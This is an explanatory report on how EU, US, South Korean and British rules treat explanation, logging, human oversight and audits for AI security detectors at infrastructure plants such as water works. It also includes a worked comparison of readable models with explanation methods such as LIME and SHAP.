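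An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. This applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance on Annex I systems identifies AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope. Security software built into a regulated product may therefore be high-risk despite the exclusion in recital 55.

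### What a high-risk system has to provide

Providers of systems under Annex III point 2 assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Five articles set out the duties relevant to explanation and auditability.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for infrastructure. It does not expressly require logs to contain the detector's version, the threshold that triggered the action, the explanation shown to the operator or the operator's response.

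Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. At the water plant, the auditor arrived nine months after the event. A company that had kept its logs for exactly six months would no longer have had any record of the event in them, although six months could be hard to defend as "appropriate" for a system that can cut off a controller. The Act largely leaves it to the company and its supplier to design logs that allow an auditor to reconstruct a shutdown.

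Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may create risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualification allows a product to have no explanation function, as long as deployers can interpret its output in some other way.

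The accuracy figure can also mislead. The detector in the cost example classifies 99.9 per cent of all windows correctly, yet nearly all of its alarms are false. Article 13 requires the provider to state accuracy metrics but doesn't specify that they include the share of alarms that are real, which is the figure the operator needs most.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

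- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, so a company could let the software block a laptop immediately and still comply. The company has to work out what a safe state is. Halting the security software at the water plant should not stop the pumps, and the engineers must decide in advance whether blocks already imposed by the software stay in place.

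Awareness of automation bias is the least precise of these requirements. The article sets no error rate, test or maximum number of alarms per shift. A provider might satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, even if operators then approve every request. Finding out whether warnings and explanations reduce over-reliance takes experiments with operators, which the Act does not require deployers to run.

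Article 26 contains the deployer's main duties. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, a duty that could apply to an analyser that has begun to read low. It must monitor the system, and if using it as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Before using the system at work, the company must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

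If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. For infrastructure, the definition includes a serious and *irreversible* disruption of management or operation, which the provider must report within two days. A false shutdown of a few hours may not qualify, because the company can restart the pumps. It could qualify if low pressure contaminated the water and someone became seriously ill.

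None of the five articles names an explanation method or sets a threshold for fidelity, so a provider may offer an interpretable model, an attribution from LIME or a written account. An explanation that regularly pointed operators to the wrong sensor would probably not allow them to interpret the output correctly, but an authority would have to use its own test to show this, because the Act contains none.

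### Who may demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

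The article excludes the systems in Annex III point 2, so residents who lose their water because of a false shutdown have no right under it to know why, even if the system that ordered the shutdown is high-risk. But the provider has to give the authorities information and logs on a reasoned request, and the deployer has to cooperate with them.

EU data protection law is unlikely to help the residents either. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. These rights concern the use of personal data, but a detector that reads chlorine levels and controller traffic makes no decisions about individual residents.

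In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

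The Court's suggestion closely resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. For the Sunday-night alarm, an example would be "If the laptop had connected on a weekday, the score would have been 0.60." An operator might find that useful, but the ruling gives her no right to it.

The technician whose laptop the software blocked is an individual, and the software may have used his personal data, but losing a connection for one night is probably not significant enough for Article 22. That would change if a security product scored employees as possible insider threats and the company dismissed someone because of the score without meaningful human review. Such a product might also count as high-risk under the employment uses in Annex III, which include monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. In that case the exception for infrastructure in Article 86 would not apply, and the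 employee could ask for an explanation.

Residents who suffer damage may still obtain some of the facts in court. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. That could help someone injured by overdosed water. Other losses, such as damage to an electricity network from a malfunctioning AI system, fall under national liability rules, which differ between countries.

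### Application dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. The European Commission draft still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, although it reports the new application dates in the preceding paragraph. This is probably an oversight, but a company relying on the exception should check the amended Article 111. It should also ask its vendor whether retraining a detector or adding an automated response could count as a significant change. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even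 if the design does not change, so municipal water utilities should find out whether they count as public authorities.

Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more concrete. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published by the EU is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the duties.

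By October 2026, the only standard available covered quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, including the planned European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. There is therefore no harmonised standard for what an infrastructure log should contain or how to show that an operator can oversee a system.

In the meantime, companies can use voluntary documents from the international standards body ISO, which do not carry the same legal presumption. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, which covers whether people can observe a system, how control passes to them and how to verify that it does. Another, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. That fits the arrangement in which a conventional interlock protects the water plant and the AI deals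 with intruders.

### What NIS2 already requires

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on cybersecurity for essential services, applies whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It generally covers medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy and drinking water, as well as designated critical entities of any size. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but several were late, so a company has to check its national rules.

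Companies must take measures to manage their cybersecurity risks, covering incident handling, business continuity and suppliers. Management must approve and oversee these measures. Companies must also report significant incidents in stages to the national authority or response team.

| Time limit | What the company reports |
| --- | --- |
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
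| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of the severity and impact, with any available signs of compromise |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on the incident, its probable cause and the countermeasures |

An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, so a false shutdown could be reportable even though no attacker was involved. The company would have to explain in its final report that its own security software had stopped the service, and identify the probable cause.

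The incident reports that NIS2 requires are difficult to write without records of the software's decisions, although the directive does not require the software to explain them. If the software isolates a controller, the company has one day to decide whether it suspects an attack. Staff will need the full decision record for the final report a month later.

### Whether security software should be exempt

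Recital 55 gives no reason for excluding cybersecurity components, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Vendors have to update detectors often because attackers change their methods quickly. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which could delay an urgent update. Compliance costs could also discourage small utilities from buying security tools, and very few OT networks have any monitoring already. Without the exclusion, providers might have to treat any AI-based network filter in a water plant as a safety component, because its failure could let an attacker in.

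Other EU laws cover such software. NIS2 regulates how the infrastructure company manages security. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products and places intrusion detection and prevention systems in a class that needs stricter assessment.

But those laws address different problems. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly concerns vulnerabilities in the product that an attacker could exploit. It doesn't require the provider to state how many of the alarms are false or to give operators the means to interpret the alarms. The AI Act also weakens the argument about updates, because it lets a provider have certain changes to a learning system assessed in advance, and these then don't count as substantial modifications.

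The strongest argument against the exclusion is that the harm depends on what the software can do to the plant, whatever its purpose. Isolating the dosing controller has the same effect on the town's water whether the software was looking for an intruder or a broken valve, and the operator who must approve it needs the same information in both cases. An exclusion based on purpose also gives vendors a reason to describe their products narrowly and to leave out a useful warning about failing equipment, which could put the whole product in the high-risk class.

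The exclusion makes sense for software that watches network traffic and sends alerts, but it is hard to justify for software that can disconnect a controller or stop a pump. A better rule would exempt security tools only if they cannot change how the physical process runs. The Commission could base this rule on the condition in its grid example that the monitor operates independently of the control systems.

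A company can already make the logging, interpretation and override functions in Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act a condition of purchase, even for an exempt tool. It can also set terms that the Act leaves open, such as the share of alarms that must be real, a test of whether the explanations match how the tool reached its decisions, and a log retention period well beyond six months.

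## Finding out what other jurisdictions require

Outside the EU, an infrastructure company will find a lot of advice about AI in control rooms but few binding duties. The most relevant AI laws tend either to exclude security software or to protect people applying for jobs and loans. The largest penalties come from cybersecurity rules that apply whether or not the software uses AI.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

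The most detailed advice is in the joint OT guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it creates no new requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

The agencies list lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT. If staff cannot follow how a model reached a decision, they will have trouble correcting its errors and auditing it, and the plant may take longer to recover from a failure. The agencies advise companies to look for interpretable models where possible and to have operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs. Existing explanation tools are meant to help developers understand a model, and the agencies leave open whether these tools are adequate for OT, so a company should not assume that an attribution display makes a model explainable enough.

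The advice on logs is more concrete. Companies should record the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps and configure the logs so investigators can trace the AI's decisions. The logs should also identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. At the water plant, that would keep an isolation command the software sent from appearing under the operator's login.

The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor can trigger human intervention. Companies should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant goes back to conventional automation. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. They also want companies to compare expected false positives with the base rate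 of real events, as in the earlier cost example.

The guidance has a gap where an autonomous security system is concerned. Its worked example of monitoring is a predictive maintenance tool that can only read data, so it doesn't show what a log should contain when software disconnects something. (The vendors Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to the document, but the advice on human involvement is still fairly strict.)

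A company can make some of the advice binding by writing it into its contracts. The agencies suggest that vendors disclose where a product contains AI, let the operator switch AI features off, and warn customers of any signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The warning clause is probably the most valuable, because without it a vendor that discovers its detector misreads a common type of chlorine analyser might fix the fault in the next release without telling anyone.

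### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. It would cover AI used at a dam that a federal agency runs, but not at a city's water plant or on a private pipeline.

Under OMB's memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, human safety or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact. An agency that disagrees in a particular case must document its determination for its chief AI officer. The definition of high-impact AI has no exception for cybersecurity software, but OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. A conventional interlock or a specification-based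 detector with hand-written rules therefore falls outside the memorandum.

For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, if necessary by querying the vendor's service and observing the results;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and obtain the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor the system in use and look for changes in its performance or circumstances;
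- train operators to interpret its output and act on it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

None of this obliges an agency to explain an individual decision. The training requirement comes closest, although OMB also wants agencies' policies to favour inherently more explainable models where possible. The signature would be more useful to an auditor because it shows who accepted the risk before the system went into service.

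OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms must act immediately, which makes waiting for human approval impracticable. An agency using such a mechanism must still decide who oversees it and who is accountable for it. Software could therefore block a laptop immediately, and perhaps stop a pump, if the agency can show that the action prevents harm.

What the operator does with a proposal to isolate a controller may affect whether it counts as a "principal basis". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted the phrase for AI in hiring in August 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that human review does not automatically take a use out of the high-impact class. The official has to review the underlying record independently. If officials only approve the AI's output, the AI remains the principal basis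 and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

OPM was writing about job applications, but its test would transfer easily to a control room. Under that test, an operator makes her own decision if she has the water tested by hand before she approves isolation, but not if she just reads the score and presses "approve". The European Commission's draft guidelines disregard the operator's approval when classifying a system. OPM's test better fits the way people work, but it is harder to apply because the agency can only find out whether its operators check by testing them.

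An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. The memorandum sets no fine. Small pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

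The deadline was 3 April 2026, and compliance was uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses and took four others out of service. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water, had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had posted no update. The Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Those were office assistants, so the new label may well be right, but the case shows that exemption depends on how an agency classifies its own systems. None of the uses FedScoop describes is a security system in a plant.

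*GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found OMB's guidance unclear on how to evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information. Agencies also cannot rely on archive rules to preserve audit evidence. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) covers August guidance that leaves agencies without a single rule on what to preserve. An agency that wants to keep its decision records should therefore require this in its own policy before its system raises the first alarm.

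### Electricity reliability standards

Grid companies have had binding cybersecurity duties for much longer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not apply to water plants.

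The CIP standards require companies to keep records, but they do not require anyone to explain a model's output. Under CIP-010, companies must authorise and document changes to the configuration of important systems, including the versions of installed software. These records could help an auditor establish which detector was running on a given night. They might not show that the vendor had retrained the model if the software kept the same version number.

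CIP-015, which the commission approved in June 2025, is the most relevant standard for anomaly detectors. It requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other covered sites have until October 2030. Companies may use AI for this but do not have to. They must keep the data on anomalous activity at least until they have finished dealing with the anomaly, so a company could lawfully delete the network traffic before an auditor arrives nine months later.

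NERC's regional bodies audit companies against these standards, and they visit the main grid operators at least every three years. These outside audits can lead to fines. But the auditors check whether the company has the required processes and follows them, and the standards contain no criterion for judging whether a detector's explanation was accurate.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

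A Montana law should be the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules for infrastructure, judging by its subject. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Laws Related to Technology* (2025), usually known as the Right to Compute Act, became law and took effect in April 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a risk management policy when an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility.

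The section requires only this policy, which must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. (The statute also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.) The deployer writes the policy after deploying the system, with no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section does not require the deployer to file the policy, keep logs, submit to an audit or explain anything to its operators, and it sets no penalty.

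Even this probably doesn't apply to security software. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits "critical artificial intelligence" to systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, but doesn't define "consequential decision". It also excludes cybersecurity, antimalware, firewall and networking technologies. Montana's exclusion is in the law itself, while the EU's is only in a recital, so a company in Montana has a stronger argument that the exclusion covers a tool able to cut off a dosing controller.

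The original bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The bill's title in BillTrack50's listing, *Creating the Right to Compute Act* (2025), still mentions "requiring shutdowns", which could mislead a compliance officer who looks no further. The deleted duty would have done more for a plant than the surviving one, because staff can rehearse switching the software off and see whether it works, whereas a company can write a policy without changing anything in the control room.

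### Decisions about individuals

California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions probably do not apply to a system that only protects a plant. California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people in lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and isolating a controller is not such a decision. From January 2027, the businesses covered must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the technology produced the result.

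Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) dates the change to 14 May 2026, when the governor signed SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about a person's access to services and opportunities such as jobs, loans and insurance. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the exclusions. Colorado's Department of Law also considers state and local governments exempt, which would leave out municipal water utilities.

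The Colorado law is still a useful comparison because its duty to explain is unusually strict. Under the rules proposed in August 2026, a deployer must be able to explain how the technology influenced the decision and accurately state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). A post-hoc explanation with low fidelity could therefore put a company in breach, even if the recipient found it clear. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) adds that companies must keep their documentation for three years and that the software may not take part in the human review of its own decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New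 Framework*. The department revised the draft on 6 October, before a hearing set for 26 October, so companies should check the final wording.

An infrastructure company could still come under the Colorado law as an employer, for example if it dismissed someone because of an insider-threat score. The company might argue that the cybersecurity exclusion applies, but it is not obvious whether it does.

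The federal government may also challenge state AI laws. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to contest those it considers unlawful. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a company has to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much closer to the EU's approach. Its areas for high-impact AI include energy supply, nuclear facilities and drinking water production. A system used in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The definition does not exclude cybersecurity, so a tool that can isolate a dosing controller could plausibly qualify.

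A business that provides high-impact AI must plan for its risks, arrange human supervision and document what it has done to make the system safe and reliable. It must also have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data. The duty to explain applies only as far as technically feasible, which may help a vendor whose model is hard to explain by any method. As a general principle, the act also gives people affected by AI access to a meaningful explanation, within similar limits.

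These duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A water utility that buys a detector for its own plant may count only as a user, which would leave the duties with the vendor. The science ministry can investigate a business and order it to correct a violation, and a business that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. When the act took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The fine is small compared with the invented $2 million cost of one false shutdown, so an order to change the product would probably worry a vendor more.

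Britain has no comparable AI law. Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025, but it recommends good practice and adds no legal duties. The binding rules are in the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require large energy and water companies to manage their cybersecurity risks, report incidents within 72 hours if they significantly disrupt the service, and submit to inspections. The maximum fine is £17 million. As under the EU's NIS2, a false shutdown could be reportable. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 to tighten these regulations, so companies should check which version is in force.

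### Audits of developers and audits of plants

Some new American laws require a different kind of AI audit. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law applies to large frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. They must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the same kind of company, with different thresholds and procedures. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, also calls for independent external evaluation, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that it is voluntary.

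A water company could not learn from an audit of a developer whether its own isolation threshold is sensible, who approved it or what the operator saw at 02:14. If a security vendor builds an alert assistant on a frontier model, a good audit result would be some evidence that the developer manages the model's dangers properly. The audit would not cover the vendor's instructions to the model, the plant's data or the company's response policy, and an error in any of them could stop the pumps. Many anomaly detectors contain no frontier model at all. A company that wants an outsider to examine its system's decisions will usually have to commission the audit itself and ensure that its contract gives the auditor access to the vendor's records.

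The table sets out what each instrument requires. Colorado is included for comparison.

| Instrument | Explain to the person affected | Make output intelligible to the operator | Keep records for an authority | Submit to an independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint OT guidance (voluntary) | No | Advised | Traceable logs advised | Regular audits advised |
| OMB M-25-21 (federal agencies, deadline April 2026) | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Training to interpret output | Yes, proof of the minimum practices | No, the reviewer belongs to the agency |
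| NERC CIP standards (grid companies) | No | No | Yes, on cybersecurity | Yes, on cybersecurity |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (since April 2025) | No | No | No, only a policy | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027, excludes cybersecurity) | Yes, the principal reasons | No | Yes, for three years | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | As a general principle, where feasible | The provider must plan explanations, where feasible | Yes, on safety measures | No |
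| British NIS Regulations (since 2018) | No | No | Yes, on security and incidents | Yes, inspections on cybersecurity |
| Illinois SB 315 (frontier developers only) | No | No | Incident reports to the state | Yes, of the developer, from 2028 |

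## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

The joint OT guidance advises companies to look for interpretable models where possible, but the laws let the company and its vendor choose the type of model. An interpretable model may miss attacks that a more complex one would catch. With an opaque model, such as a large neural network, the company needs post-hoc explanations, which take time to compute and may misdescribe the model.

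A small invented alarm shows how the options differ. At the water plant, the flow to the town is unusually high, and a drain valve upstream of the flow meter reports that it is open. Hot weather could explain the flow and maintenance could explain the valve. The two together make little sense, because an open drain should lower the flow to the town. A neural network gives these scores:

| Flow to the town | Drain valve | Score |
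| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | Closed, as usual | 0.10 |
| High | Closed, as usual | 0.40 |
| Typical | Open | 0.20 |
| High | Open | 0.90 |

The software alerts the operator above 0.70, so only the combination raises an alarm.

### Models that people can read

An engineer could replace the network with a rule: "Raise an alarm if the drain valve is open and the flow to the town has not fallen." Engineers can write such rules, or an algorithm can learn a short list of them from past attacks. Anyone can check a single rule, but a list of several hundred, with exceptions that depend on each other, is too complicated to follow in practice.

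A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, and each path through the tests ends in an output. A tree four tests deep has at most 16 endings, so an operator can follow the whole path behind an alarm, but a tree 20 tests deep can have more than a million. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, which is why Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) class it with neural networks as a black box in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security.

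An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. An engineer can plot the curve for flow and see how much each value adds to the score. But a purely additive model can't represent combinations of inputs. The best additive fit to the four scores in the table misses each by 0.10. One extra term for the pair fixes this. The score then starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.30 if the flow is high, by 0.10 if the drain is open, and by another 0.40 if both are true. A plant with 51 sensors and actuators has 1,275 possible pairs, though, so the designer has to pick a few.

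Physical invariants are relationships that hold as long as the plant and its instruments work properly. For a tank with straight sides, the change in level equals inflow minus outflow, multiplied by the time and divided by the tank's area. If a tank with an area of 50 square metres takes in 120 cubic metres an hour and releases 90, its level should rise by 10 centimetres in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows no rise, one of the three readings is wrong or the tank is leaking. An alarm based on this mismatch needs no separate explanation, but an intruder who falsifies all three readings consistently will not trigger it.

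A more recent approach builds the plant's known connections into a neural network. Each sensor, pump or valve is a point in a graph, and lines join the points that share a pipe or a control signal. The network predicts each reading from the neighbouring ones and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from its predictions. These models are only partly readable, because an engineer can check the graph against the plant's drawings but can't follow the calculation inside the network.

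Readability also depends on the inputs. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that replaced input names with integers, which made readable models opaque. An operator who sees "alarm because input 17 exceeds 0.62" learns very little, even if the model is a single rule.

### Four ways to explain an opaque model

LIME, the method that Paul and colleagues applied to solar equipment, explains one alarm at a time by fitting a simple local model, known as a local surrogate:

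1. Make many altered copies of the alarm's readings, for example with the drain valve set back to closed.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original alarm.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded scores.

The weights in that sum are the attribution. For the drain-valve alarm, if all four combinations count equally, LIME gives 0.50 to flow and 0.30 to the valve. If each changed reading halves a copy's weight, the attributions are 0.57 and 0.37. Neither answer is wrong, but they differ because of a setting, not anything in the plant. With more inputs, LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same alarm may rank the sensors differently. Some copies may also describe physically impossible states, and nobody knows how reliable the model's scores are for those.

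SHAP uses a formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members, and SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the model's score when it receives the real readings for only the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. The second bracket is the amount that input i adds to the score once the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

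With two inputs there are only two orders, so each weight is one half:

- Flow: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50
- Valve: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the alarm's score and the score for typical readings. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (Ayan, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) calls this property local accuracy and lists two others. Missingness means that an absent input gets no share. Consistency means that an input's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

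None of these properties guarantees that the operator learns why the alarm went off. Half of the 0.80 comes from the combination of high flow and an open drain, and the formula splits that half equally between the two inputs. An operator who reads "flow 0.50, valve 0.30" would probably check the flow meter first. She would not learn that the two readings contradict each other, which she could have read directly in the engineer's rule.

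The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water plant that researchers use for experiments, has 51 sensors and actuators. They form 2 to the power 51, or about 2.25 quadrillion, combinations. A computer that scored a million combinations a second would need 71 years to explain one alarm.

Software therefore estimates the shares by sampling. It adds the real readings one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the score, and averages the results over many orders. For 51 inputs, 1,000 orders take about 51,000 runs of the model, or roughly five seconds if a run takes a tenth of a millisecond. Halving the random error takes four times as long. A detector that reads the last 60 values of every sensor has 3,060 inputs, unless the designer groups them. Decision trees and random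 forests do not need sampling, because the TreeSHAP algorithm can use their structure to calculate the shares quickly.

Attribution methods may need changes before they work on plant data. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) say these methods do not easily apply to industrial anomaly detectors, and adapted eight of them for their tests.

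To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the readings closest to the real ones that would bring the score down to 0.70 or below. For the drain-valve alarm, it could report that the score would have been 0.40 with the drain closed, or 0.20 with typical flow. Which one the operator sees depends on how the software measures closeness. Counterfactuals are easy to read, but operators can easily mistake them for instructions, and closing the drain valve would silence the alarm without removing an intruder. Counterfactuals can also help an intruder, since they describe how to avoid triggering the alarm, and Nadeem and colleagues count attackers among the people who use explanations.

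A surrogate tree describes the whole model, not just one alarm. An engineer runs the opaque model on many cases, records its outputs and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them, including any that are wrong. A tree with two questions reproduces the drain-valve alarm and, unlike the SHAP shares, shows that both conditions are necessary. However, it omits the model's scores of 0.40 for high flow alone and 0.20 for an open drain alone. High agreement between tree and model can be misleading when alarms are rare. The detector in the earlier cost example raises an alarm in about 0.1 per cent of its one-minute windows, so a tree that never raised an alarm would agree with it 99.9 per cent of the time.

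### Accuracy, detail and time

Explainability involves at least three trade-offs that a company can measure separately, although people often talk about a single one between accuracy and explainability.

A readable model may detect attacks less accurately than an opaque one. To find out, the company has to train both on the same data and compare the attacks they miss and the false alarms they raise. Adding SHAP or LIME to an existing detector does not change its accuracy, because the detector still gives the same scores.

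Simplifying an explanation removes detail. The SHAP shares don't show the conflict between the flow and the valve, and a display that lists only the top three of 51 inputs leaves out more. Readable models have the same problem if the operator's screen shows only two of the twelve rules that contributed to an alarm.

Computing an explanation can take much longer than making the decision. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* cites a detector that classifies network traffic in 0.03 milliseconds, and a five-second SHAP calculation would take more than 150,000 times as long. Five seconds is still short compared with a phone call to a technician or a water test, and the delay matters only if the response has to wait for the explanation. At the water plant, the software can block the laptop at once and compute the explanation while the operator reads the alarm. A busy security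 operations centre can develop a backlog, because 1,000 alerts at five seconds each would keep one computer busy for 83 minutes.

A vendor who says that explanations would make the detector less accurate is talking about replacing the model with a readable one. If the vendor proposes to add an explanation method to the existing model, the company should ask how much detail the explanations leave out and how long they take to produce.

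### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

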